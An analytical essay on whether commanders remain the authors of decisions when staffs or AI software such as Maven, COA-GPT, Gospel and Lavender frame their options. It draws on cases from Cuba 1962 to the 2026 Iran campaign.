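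The choice of weights can also determine a matrix's result in advance. Schropfer (2016), a captain writing in the journal of the Army's Chemical Corps, gives an example in which four criteria have weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1. One plan ranks first on the heaviest criterion and second on the other three, and it ties at 18 with a plan that ranks the opposite way. The tie goes to the plan that leads on the heaviest criterion, so the other three criteria don't affect the result. To avoid this, he advises keeping the largest weight at least one below the sum of the others. By that rule, counting casualties three times as much as speed or simplicity is enough to decide the ford example, so whoever sets that weight has in effect chosen the plan. Schropfer cautions against deciding from the matrix alone, because the numbers that go into it are largely subjective.

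Steering a decision doesn't always work. Chersicla's example is Nicias, an Athenian general who opposed an expedition against Syracuse in Sicily in 415 BC. He failed to talk the assembly out of it, so he described the force it would need as extravagantly as he could, hoping the cost would put people off. The Athenians instead concluded that so large an expedition must be safe, and became keener to send it.

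A framer can also offer variations on a single plan, as General George Patton did during the Battle of the Bulge in 1944. Duggan recounts that Patton prepared three versions of his counterattack for Eisenhower, his superior, and did not much care which one Eisenhower chose. Patton's troops were already moving. Eisenhower chose between the versions, but the counterattack itself was Patton's idea. Duggan presents this as a success, and it was, so a decision can be excellent even when it is not wholly the commander's own.

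### Two presidents and their options

The best-known disputes about framed options involve American presidents. Like a commander, a president chooses among options that officers prepare, but is not an officer who leads a force and often has no military experience. These disputes are well known partly because former officials talk to reporters, which colonels' staffs seldom do.

In autumn 2009 Barack Obama spent two months asking his military advisers for a range of options on Afghanistan. "You have given me one option," he told the military leadership at the eighth meeting of the review, on 11 November, according to Bob Woodward's account, which Outside the Beltway's *Woodward* quotes at length. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that they had tried to present a range. But by general admission two of the options were nowhere near feasible, and the other two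 were variations on sending 40,000 more troops. Earlier previews of Woodward's book, quoted by The Daily Signal, also mention a "low risk option" of 80,000, which makes 40,000 look moderate, whatever the Pentagon meant by it.

Vice President Joe Biden had worked with General James Cartwright, Mullen's deputy, on another option, a plan for 20,000 troops with the narrower mission of hunting insurgents and training Afghan forces. According to Woodward, Mullen told Cartwright, "We're not providing that." A decision-maker who is shown a throwaway option can at least ask about it, but Obama learned of this plan only because Biden had helped to draw it up.

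In *Obama's Wars*, Woodward (2010) says he relied on extensive interviews with people who were there, including a 75-minute on-the-record interview with Obama. Participants in a quarrel tend to remember it in their own favour, so the exact words deserve some caution. The officers may also have been sincere. Mullen later explained that he "didn't see any other path", and an adviser who believes only one plan can work cannot honestly offer a second. The two sides also expected different things. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) cites the defence scholar Janine Davidson, who observed that civilians ask for options before they give clear guidance, while officers expect the guidance first. A president who asks for alternatives and a staff that is waiting to hear their purpose can each conclude that the other is being obstructive.

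In December Obama ordered 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan, as Military Strategy Magazine (2013) records. Small Wars Journal's *Woodward describes Obama's incoherent "terms sheet"* (2010) reports that he dictated six single-spaced pages of detailed specifications for the strategy, which suggests he did more than approve the staff's proposal. Yet Small Wars Journal's *Book review* (2010) describes the same events as a surrender to the generals and quotes Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, as saying that "no Democratic president can go against military advice". Marsh (2014), in *Obama's Surge*, calls the outcome a political compromise, in which officials' preferences followed partly from the posts they held. Obama set the terms, but he seems to have had much less say over the range of options within which he was bargaining. He had as much influence as he did because he noticed that the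 options were alike, complained, and had a vice president and a four-star general who would work on an alternative.

Presidents also shape the options and advice the military gives them. Payne (2023) finds that over Iraq, both the Bush and Obama administrations bargained with the military over troop numbers, bypassed officers who disagreed with them, and skewed the process towards the advice they wanted.

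In the second case, the president took an option his advisers reportedly never meant him to take. On 27 December 2019, rockets hit an Iraqi base near Kirkuk and killed an American contractor. The next day, officials gave Donald Trump a list of options, including strikes on Iranian ships, on missile sites and on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq. According to a New York Times report that Firstpost republished, the Pentagon added the killing of Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general, mainly to make the other options look reasonable. Trump chose to strike the militias. A few days later, after protesters had stormed the grounds of the US embassy in Baghdad, he astonished senior officers by choosing to kill Soleimani. An American drone killed the general outside Baghdad airport on 3 January 2020.

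The claim that this option was a throwaway comes from unnamed officials, and there is some evidence against it. A spokeswoman for General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called some of the characterisations false without saying which. MSNBC published a report that Trump had authorised the killing seven months earlier, on condition that Iran's aggression led to an American death and that he gave final approval. Officials said the option was on the list because of that earlier authorisation.

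The fullest account comes from General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, in a memoir extract published by Middle East Transparent as *Inside the decision to assassinate Iran's ruthless general*. When he took command in March 2019, he asked for a plan to strike Soleimani, found it unsatisfying, and had his special operations task force develop better ones. After the rocket attack, he recommended striking the militia's supply sites and not Soleimani. Knowing that the president was interested, he also sent up a paper on what might follow if the United States killed Soleimani. McKenzie dates the order to 29 December, before the trouble at the embassy that the newspaper report treats as the trigger.

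If McKenzie is right, his command had prepared the option seriously for months. Somebody in Washington could still have put it on a slide as a decoy, because the people who present an option may not intend it as seriously as the people who wrote it.

It is hard to argue that anyone steered Trump into this choice, since by every account he went further than his military advisers had recommended. Whether the decision was his own is still open to doubt, because he may not have had good information. McKenzie writes that Trump was hearing from advisers that Iran would not retaliate, a view that nobody at Central Command or in the intelligence agencies shared. Within days, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops. A mistaken belief doesn't make a decision someone else's, but Trump's reasons for this one depended partly on which advisers he had heard.

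In *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?* (2020), Friend, Karlin and Schulman, who had all worked on such decisions in government, describe a "Goldilocks" briefing. It offers one option that is too mild, one that is too extreme and one that is just right, and the options meant for rejection get much less planning than the favourite. This assumes, they write, that decision-makers "are in on the gag", and some aren't. They want officials to check each option for legality, feasibility, proportion and fit with wider aims, so that bad ones don't reach the president.

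This cure, however, gives the framers more power. The Week's *Trump's previous national security team reportedly talked him out of killing Soleimani* cites former White House officials who thought that Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, probably would not have presented the option at all. A president who never sees an option because his defence secretary distrusts his judgement has lost some control over the decision, even if the omission is wise. The Goldilocks briefing at least left Trump free to choose an option that nobody expected him to choose.

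### Options that nobody left out

Mullen knew about the smaller troop plan and kept it back, but options can also go missing without anyone withholding them. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, described how this happens in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. One of the book's three models treats what a government does as the output of large organisations that follow standard procedures. Leaders can start, stop and sometimes adjust these procedures, but at any given moment they can order little beyond what the existing equipment, people and routines are already set up to do.

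Allison's main example is an air strike on Cuba that John F. Kennedy did not order. Some of Kennedy's advisers asked whether a small, "surgical" attack could destroy the Soviet missiles and little else. The Air Force offered them a plan of some 500 sorties that also covered airfields, storage depots and the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo, because it had adapted a plan made for a broader attack. Planners assumed that only wide bombing would hit the missiles, since Air Force manuals classed them as mobile. In the second week of the crisis, someone looked more closely and found that moving the missiles would take about six days. According to Allison, the small strike became a realistic option only after that.

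The example is imperfect because some of the military's doubts were sound. On 21 October officers told Kennedy that even a successful attack was not certain to destroy every missile they knew about. But the word "mobile" in the manual had been shaping the president's choices for days, and whoever put it there had surely never thought about this decision.

Marsh's study of the Afghan surge uses another of Allison's models, in which decisions come out of bargaining between officials with different posts and interests. An option that an official has suppressed can be easier to recover than one that a routine never produced. A rival may know of the suppressed plan and leak it, or build another, as Biden and Cartwright did, but nobody can leak a plan that was never made. The civilians in 1962 had to think of the small strike themselves and then keep asking why it was impossible. Software that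 leaves out an option because its designers never provided for it is more like the Air Force manual than like Mullen's suppression of a plan.

### What a flawed precedent can support

None of this shows that staffs usually decide for their commanders. On any reasonable view, the plan Wharton assembles from his staff's options is his own, and so is the colonel's when her officers test an idea that she came up with. These cases support the weak version of the argument, which says only that a decision can still be the commander's own when other people frame the options.

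The strong version needs more, and faults in staff practice seriously weaken it. A staff can present three courses of action and a recommendation after honest work, after an operations officer has steered the choice, or after the colonel has made up her mind on the first day. How far the decision is her own depends on which of these happened, and so on how many of the six conditions held. Software that produces three options and a recommendation copies only the format these cases share, and that format is not evidence that the decision is the commander's own.

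A defender of AI might answer that software only has to do as well as real staffs, which present throwaways and skip wargames. That is a reasonable standard for the quality of plans, and armies can test it, but it doesn't show that the decision is the commander's own. If a colonel steered by her staff was not really the author of her decision, she is no more its author when a machine frames the options the same way. Officers don't defend the bad practice either. They use "throwaway" derisively, and Brender and Chersicla both wrote to tell planners to stop. Armies are prepared to defend the staff that presents real alternatives and says which ones it dropped, so a defender of AI has to show that the software does the same.

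The research on single-option planning also offers defenders a better precedent than the one they usually cite. If the colonel brings her own plan and the software looks for ways it could fail, the machine takes over the part of the staff's work that least threatens her ownership of the decision. She would still have to check what the software tested and what it left out. But her own plan gives her something to judge its findings against, which a commander who starts from the machine's list may not have.

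## Is a target list the same kind of thing as a course of action?

The colonel's staff gave her two courses of action for taking the bridge, one by the road and one by the ford, and picking one meant giving up the other. Suppose her staff also gives her a list of twelve places around the bridge where it thinks the enemy has anti-tank weapons, and asks to shell them before the attack. She can approve any number of them, from none to all twelve. Each entry is a target nomination, a formal proposal to put a person or object on a list for attack.

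The argument from staff practice is based on the work of the planning staff, which produces courses of action. Targeting software mostly helps produce target nominations, which commanders handle differently.

Comparing two plans exposes the faults of each. A colonel choosing between a road and a ford may not notice how many soldiers she would lose on the road until she compares the two routes. A target nomination comes without a competing plan. The only alternative to shelling an orchard is not shelling it, and no one briefs her on that as a plan. So she has to accept or refuse each target by a standard she already holds, such as how sure she must be that there is a gun in the orchard.

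She can't compare all the possible decisions on a target list either. Leaving amendments aside, two plans allow three answers: the road, the ford or neither. Twelve nominations, with a yes or no for each, allow 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. No staff could set these side by side, so she goes down the list entry by entry.

Mistakes also affect a plan and a target list differently. A plan with one weak part may still be better than the alternatives, and officers can often repair it in the wargame. But if the twelfth entry on the list is really a farmer's truck, the eleven correct entries don't protect the farmer. Each entry may involve its own decision to kill, so the colonel can be the author of the other eleven decisions without being the author of that one.

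Rejecting a whole plan is disruptive, whereas a commander can easily cross out one entry on a target list and keep the rest. But she has to divide her time and questions among all the entries, which makes other conditions for authorship harder to meet.

The entries aren't wholly separate, though. If the artillery has shells for only eight positions, somebody must compare the twelve and rank them. And shelling six guns may achieve nothing if the other six still cover the road. A commander who considers the entries only one at a time could miss this.

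### Who frames a target list

Armies have a separate staff procedure for target lists. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof (2018) describes NATO's version, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The procedure has six phases, though in practice they overlap and staff return to earlier ones. The main decision-maker is the joint force commander, who commands all the services in a campaign.

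| Phase | What it produces | Who frames it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Goals, limits and tasks that every target must serve | Political leaders, then the joint force commander |
| 2. Target development | A prioritised list of targets | Intelligence analysts, legal and other advisers, and the air, land, sea and special operations commands |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | A suitable weapon for each target and an estimate of the harm to civilians | Weapons and intelligence specialists |
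| 4. Commander's decision and assignment | Final approval, and a command to carry out each attack | The commander decides, on the list and weapon pairings from phases 2 and 3 |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | A detailed plan, then the attack | Planners and crews in the command that received the task |
| 6. Assessment | A judgement of what the attack achieved and whether it was lawful | Analysts, whose findings feed the next round of guidance |

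Even the commander works within limits that others set. In a NATO campaign, the North Atlantic Council, where all member states sit, approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots, before the commander starts.

The second phase matters most for this comparison. Analysts study how an enemy system works and where it is vulnerable. Vetting then checks the intelligence, including whether the supposed gun is a gun and is still behind the mill. Validation covers whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it, what harm it might do to civilians, and what would happen if nobody attacked it. The subordinate commands nominate the targets that survive. A working group reviews them several times before a board with legal, political and other advisers presents them to the commander, who approves, disapproves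 or suspends each one. Suspending one target, for example because the intelligence is thin, does not delay the others.

Operations officers lead planning, but intelligence staff do most of the work on targets. Ekelhof reports estimates that 85 to 90 percent of targeting is an intelligence job. Targeting software therefore most resembles the intelligence officer who told the colonel where the guns were. The colonel did not choose between that officer's findings in the way she chose between the road and the ford.

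Much of this framing takes place before any commander has given guidance. A full study of an enemy's air defences can take months, and Ekelhof thinks analysts should preferably begin it in peacetime. According to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, Israel "banks" targets before a conflict, using AI-enabled databases that track and update them. A target developed two years ago reflects the analyst's idea of the war until validation links it to the current commander's purpose. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that without such a link, operations can become "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

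The phases are also less orderly in war than on paper. Danielsson and Ljungkvist (2022), in *A choking(?) engine of war*, call them the military's own idealised picture and contrast them with what people did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The cell that matched targets to aircraft had planned to work twelve hours a day but ended up working around the clock. A senior legal adviser recalled that some targets that emerged during the day's flying got no legal review before the strike, especially when troops in contact with the enemy wanted air support.

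Some faults in the human process are good reasons to use software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that American air planners have mostly kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different headquarters. If a building is moved to the no-strike list because of new information, a planner with yesterday's copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single shared list would remove that danger and leave the commander's judgement intact.

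### A pilot who never sees the target

Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, shows how widely armies already spread control over an attack. It describes an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain, with bombs that steer themselves by satellite to a set of coordinates.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact aim point, a recommended number and type of bombs, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a weather forecast. The pilot then finds the target by flying to the area from which the bombs can reach it. The pilot can't see the compound through the cloud and relies on the people who validated it, the aircraft's systems and the bomb's guidance. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not need to ask permission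 again. A computer suggests the best moment for release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb guides itself to the aim point. The pilot never gathers intelligence on the compound or considers whether the attack is lawful.

Article 36, the organisation behind the phrase "meaningful human control", says that pressing a button when a computer gives the cue, without understanding the situation, isn't human control in any real sense. The pilot may fail that standard, but Ekelhof notes that the pilot may also pass, having been properly briefed and knowing what the bomb should do to a known target. She thinks the right question is whether the military as an organisation controls its targeting, because several people made the important decisions earlier. She calls this distributed control.

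Her case study helps the argument from staff practice. In conventional bombing, armies don't expect first-hand knowledge of the target from the pilot or from the commander at the targeting board, who relies on other people's vetting. A critic who objects that an officer approving a machine's nomination lacks such knowledge would have to accept that conventional bombing was outside human control before AI.

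However, the argument is supposed to show that the decision is the commander's own. If control over the attack belongs partly to analysts, lawyers, weapons specialists and a pilot, then presumably the judgement behind it does too. A defender can use Ekelhof to argue that an army may properly attack targets that no single person fully understands. That position is respectable, but holding it means giving up part of the second premise, that a choice among other people's options is still the commander's.

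The pilot's ignorance is also tolerable only because somebody else knows what the pilot doesn't. Ekelhof allows that technologies can hold part of the distributed control, so a defender could count software as one more contributor. This works as long as people elsewhere in the chain check its work. If one system finds the compound, confirms what it is and estimates the civilian harm, the pilot's work doesn't change, but the system has replaced several people who could have caught each other's mistakes.

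The example is also an easy one, because the target was a fixed military building that planners had studied in advance. Ekelhof points out that pilots who receive a target in flight sometimes don't know what type of target it is.

### How a targeting system finds and displays targets

When Ekelhof wrote in 2018, the Pentagon's Project Maven had just begun using AI on drone video, because analysts were spending 80 percent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets. She warned that software that selects what data people see could influence targeting at least as much as software that fires a weapon. She didn't think people would inevitably lose control, since better information might also give them more control.

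Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, grew out of that project. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports how widely it is used. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data-analysis systems. The fullest public account of how it works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

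The system first gathers data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources. Such a system can combine many kinds of data, including drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents.

Next it detects objects using computer-vision models, programs trained on labelled pictures to recognise things such as vehicles. The models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. Such models commonly give each label a confidence score, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco caution that the score can be high even when the label is wrong. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels.

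In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, and Maven then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, using time to strike, distance and fuel. The public evidence that Maven also ranks targets is thinner, although Park and colleagues cite reports that Anthropic's language model Claude has helped to prioritise potential targets within it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that such systems in general can prioritise threats for a corps's artillery staff to engage.

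Finally, the system displays all this on one map, from which the user can order the strike and watch the result. The models' filtering is easy to overlook here, because a vehicle they miss has no box around it. An analyst could still find the vehicle in the original video, but the system exists largely so that analysts don't have to watch all the video.

In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised Maven for going from "identifying a target to now coming up with a course of action" and then to the strike. He seems to have used "course of action" to mean a way of hitting one target. In the demonstrations, the user selects a target and then compares real options for striking it, such as an aircraft that can arrive sooner and one with more fuel. The comparison doesn't help anyone decide whether to attack. If defenders of the software cite the planning staff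 as precedent, the shared term can make the choice of weapon look like the colonel's choice between two plans.

Target lists and courses of action may also be merging. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. Tucker (2026) reports on another such tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*.

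### How COA-GPT drafts a plan

In *COA-GPT*, two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory had a language model write the whole plan (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). They used versions of GPT-4, which later models far surpass, so their results are little evidence of what software can do now. But they published the instructions they gave the model, which show in detail what happens to staff practice when someone turns it into a program.

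The standing instructions describe the model as an assistant to military commanders and include three short passages of doctrine listing forms of manoeuvre, offensive tasks and defensive tasks. The user then adds the mission, the terrain and the type and position of every unit on both sides. In the experiment, the mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. Within seconds the model returns a plan with a name, a short description and one command for each unit, either to advance to a point and fight whatever is on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. The program draws the plan on a map, the user comments in ordinary English, and the model revises it.

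Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a version of the computer game StarCraft II that they had adapted to the scenario. For each version of the system, they generated five plans and ran each one ten times. A plan gained 10 points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for every retreat over a bridge and every friendly unit lost. With only text input and no human feedback, COA-GPT beat the earlier AI methods on average. After human feedback, the best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert. Its plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, possibly because each unit kept its first command throughout the battle, while the human could redirect units at any time.

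To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave every plan the same two comments. The first was to have both aviation units attack the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scouts to one of the bridges and split most of the remaining force into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. These comments supplied much of the plan, so the improvement partly reflects the quality of the humans' ideas. It does show that the model could follow direction, which matters if the commander is to remain the author of the plan.

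It is less clear whether COA-GPT could offer a commander a real choice. Goecks and Waytowich describe users choosing among several plans, but in their experiment they prompted COA-GPT for a single course of action. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the system could produce plans that differed in substance.

The software also changes the staff's screening tests. A staff uses them to reject plans, but COA-GPT's template tells the model to explain why its plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, so even a bad plan comes with arguments in its favor. Completeness, which for a staff includes supply and what follows success, becomes a rule that every unit must have a command.

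Later systems assign parts of the work to AI agents. Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, has put planning agents into the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises claims that agents can build a simulation scenario in hours instead of weeks and that, in independent tests, planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster with work at least as good. The claims accompany an e-book from Scale AI, whose sponsored page *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* applies the figure to planning as a whole. Mission analysis comes before the options are developed, so speeding it up may not affect the commander's choice of plan, although whoever describes the problem has some influence over which plans look sensible.

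### Criteria that people write and criteria that models learn

Both the staff's decision matrix and a targeting model turn a judgement into a number. In the matrix, the colonel can see that casualties have a weight of 3, ask why, and change it to 2. A very simple learned model would also add up weighted scores, though each score might be for a feature of a picture, such as a long thin shape or nearby tyre tracks. The important difference is that nobody chooses the model's weight for tyre tracks. Engineers give the model pictures that people have labelled "gun" or "not a gun", and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. A modern vision model has millions of weights, and few if any correspond to a reason a commander would recognise.

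Learned criteria can be better than written ones. A rule such as "report any vehicle with a long barrel" misses a gun under a net, which a model might detect from faint signs that no one thought to write down. But a model can also learn the wrong criteria. If most of the guns in the training pictures stood beside trees, it may have learned partly to look for trees. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a model trained on European or winter scenes that then has to find tanks in a desert.

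Park and colleagues see a similar trade-off in planning software. Systems that follow explicit rules from doctrine are easy to interpret, while those that learn directly from data adapt better but can't readily justify their output. They propose combining the two but haven't shown that the combination keeps both advantages. COA-GPT suggests one difficulty. Its instructions require a plan to balance cost and risk against the advantage gained, but the model's training determines what it treats as a good balance, so a commander can read the criterion and still not know how the model applies it.

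The commander can still control one number in a learned system, the score a detection needs before the system shows it. Suppose that with a threshold of 0.9 the colonel sees eleven possible gun positions, ten of them real. At 0.6 she sees twenty-four, sixteen of them real. The lower threshold adds six guns that could kill her soldiers and seven places where there is no gun and there may be civilians. Choosing between these thresholds is a decision about acceptable risk, and it belongs in the commander's guidance as much as the weight on casualties does. If an engineer set the threshold months earlier, the engineer made that decision for her. To set it herself, she would need test results from similar ground, because she can't tell from the scores alone how many of the positions are real.

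Experienced people also use criteria they can't fully write down. An intelligence officer may sense that a parked truck looks wrong long before they can explain why. Armies can accept this because vetting and validation later test the hunch against written standards. The same arrangement could work for software, with a model suggesting where to look and people checking each suggestion against the commander's criteria and the law.

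Validation works best when the label names something that people can check independently. If a model labels a shape in an orchard as a gun, an analyst can examine the picture or ask for another. Ekelhof's examples of labels that software might apply also include "combatant" and "hostile intent", which no photograph can confirm. When a system scores how likely a person is to pose a threat, as Lavender does, the label already contains much of the judgement that the validating officer is meant to make. An officer with no evidence beyond the data behind the score can't check it independently.

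## What changes when options arrive in thousands and in seconds?

The colonel could review the twelve suspected gun positions around her bridge in about an hour. Targeting software can give her a list a hundred times as long, and a new one the next morning. A longer list divides a commander's time among more targets, and a faster campaign shortens the time available to review them. Both threaten the commander's judgement by leaving less time for each decision.

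Suppose a commander spends a twelve-hour day judging proposals and does nothing else.

| Proposals in the day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 3 courses of action | 4 hours |
| 100 target nominations | about 7 minutes |
| 1,000 target nominations | about 43 seconds |

With four hours for a plan, she can question the officers who wrote it and send someone to look at the riverbank. In seven minutes she can read a summary, study a picture or two and ask an analyst a question if one is nearby. In 43 seconds she can read a label and glance at the picture. Real commanders would have even less time, since they also have to eat, sleep and run a battle.

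An army could divide the work among ten officers, including the colonel, and give each of 1,000 nominations seven minutes, but she would then judge at most a tenth of them herself. The rest would depend on how much certainty the other nine officers considered enough. This can work if her guidance is so specific that any of the ten would decide a given case the same way. She would then set the policy they apply, but would not make most of the individual decisions.

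### Errors that survive review

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 percent of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and that reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors at a slow pace but only 20 percent at a fast one. Losing review time would then raise the number of missed errors from 20 to 40.

errors left = nominations × share wrong × share missed

At the slow pace, 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 leaves 20 errors. At the fast pace, 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 leaves 40.

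If reviewers had only a hundred nominations and more time for each, the same error rate would produce five errors, of which they would miss two. The fast thousand leaves twenty times as many errors undetected, because the list is ten times longer and reviewers miss twice the share of errors. To get back to two missed errors at the fast pace, the software would have to be wrong about one nomination in 400 instead of one in 20. Software that accurate could be possible, but the army would need to know its error rate in the war it is actually fighting.

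In the example, all errors are also equally easy to catch. In practice, some can be caught only by a specific, slow check, such as comparing this year's satellite picture with one from ten years ago. If nobody has time for that check, reviewers may miss every error of that kind, however alert they are.

### What a filter hides

If the software cuts a list of 1,000 to the best hundred, the colonel again has seven minutes for each, but the software has made 900 decisions that she doesn't see. Her reviewers can't correct those decisions, because they look only at what is on the screen.

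Some of the 900 may be real guns that will fire on her soldiers. If the software filters plans instead of targets, it may remove the plan that would have led to the fewest deaths. The filter also hides whether the top hundred are good enough to attack, because they only had to score higher than the rest, and a hundred weak candidates look much like a hundred strong ones on a screen.

Staffs also discard options, but officers who started with six ideas and dropped four can usually say in a minute or two what the four were. Software can store all 900 options it rejected, but one person reviewing them at seven minutes each would need nine twelve-hour days.

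A commander can have someone check a random sample of the rejects. At the same pace, fifty would take one officer six hours. If the officer finds that the software was right to exclude all fifty, the colonel can be about 95 percent confident that it wrongly excluded fewer than 6 percent of the 900. That still allows for roughly fifty bad exclusions, but it is far better than knowing nothing about the rejects.

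### The Air Force's speed trials

In 2025 the US Air Force compared people with planning software in three trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). After the first trial, it said AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

DASH 2, held near Las Vegas that summer, concerned matching aircraft and weapons to targets that someone had already identified. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, six company teams and one in-house team watched crews work without AI and built tools for them, then crews with the tools competed against crews without them. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said that the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten courses of action,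 while the human operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense calculated this as a 400-fold difference in speed.

Not all ten plans would have worked. Claude gave the example of a plan that sends a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target under cloud. An officer who doesn't know the weapon well could easily miss a mistake like that. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, and Claude expected later versions to do better.

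Even so, the trial shows that once software writes the plans, the time goes into checking them. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, ten plans take twenty minutes, which is longer than the human crew needed to write its three. A headquarters gets the full benefit of producing plans in eight seconds only if it checks them very little.

The DASH 3 experiment in September 2025 reduced the worry about bad plans. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems ranging from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled and drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that 97 percent of the best system's options were "viable" and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the options people produced. It also reports that AI systems could produce options in under a minute, while people typically took about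 19 minutes.

The 48 percent figure is weak evidence of how well experienced staff officers plan in their own field. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that most of them knew air operations and little else, and that one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents. The people forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure, while the developers of the winning tool had tidied every spreadsheet and reworked the text so that their software could process it. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical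 human performance.

None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing options is only one of the 13 steps in the project's model of planning. The scenario gave people unfamiliar problems and too much to read, but real wars do too, so that is no reason to dismiss the result. It is good evidence that software can produce workable plans quickly when somebody has prepared its data. It doesn't show whether the plans differed in substance, or whether a commander would have accepted their risks. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and good starting points. An officer who uses a plan as a starting point, and has time to finish it, is still doing a planner's job.

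### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used targeting software on a larger scale than any trial. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) write that two systems heavily inform the Israeli army's strategic and operational actions: Gospel, which proposes structures as targets, and Lavender, which deals with individuals.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, gave the best-known figure for Gospel in a 2023 interview with the Israeli news site Ynet. He said the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that in the 2021 war the machine produced 100 a day and the army attacked half of them. That is 730 times the old rate. In the first month of the war that began in October 2023, the army said its targets division had identified more than 12,000 targets, but didn't say how many of them came from software.

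The figures for Lavender are in dispute. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 percent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

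One officer working twelve-hour days could review 37,000 names in 17 days at 20 seconds each, but would need almost a year at seven minutes each. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked, and checking that a target is male wouldn't catch the errors that were men.

The army rejected this account. In a statement that The Guardian published, it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. Nobody outside the army can check either version. If analysts did examine each target independently, the length of the list matters much less. But calling Lavender a database doesn't answer the officers' main charge that people approved names too fast to examine them.

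### Operation Epic Fury and the school at Minab

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. By the twelfth day, American forces had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day, which is roughly one every three minutes. Many staffs were working in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, but no single commander can have weighed most of them.

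The role of the language model Claude inside Maven is less clear. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could describe the same process. It would help to know how many suggestions the officers rejected, but that number doesn't seem to be public.

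On the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and other counts reach 175 or more. Livingstone (2026) writes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

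At first, officials played down any link to AI, telling The New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error and unlikely to be new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same, citing its own sources. According to The Decoder's summary of a later, more detailed Los Angeles Times article, an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but the note went unseen because military systems didn't share data.

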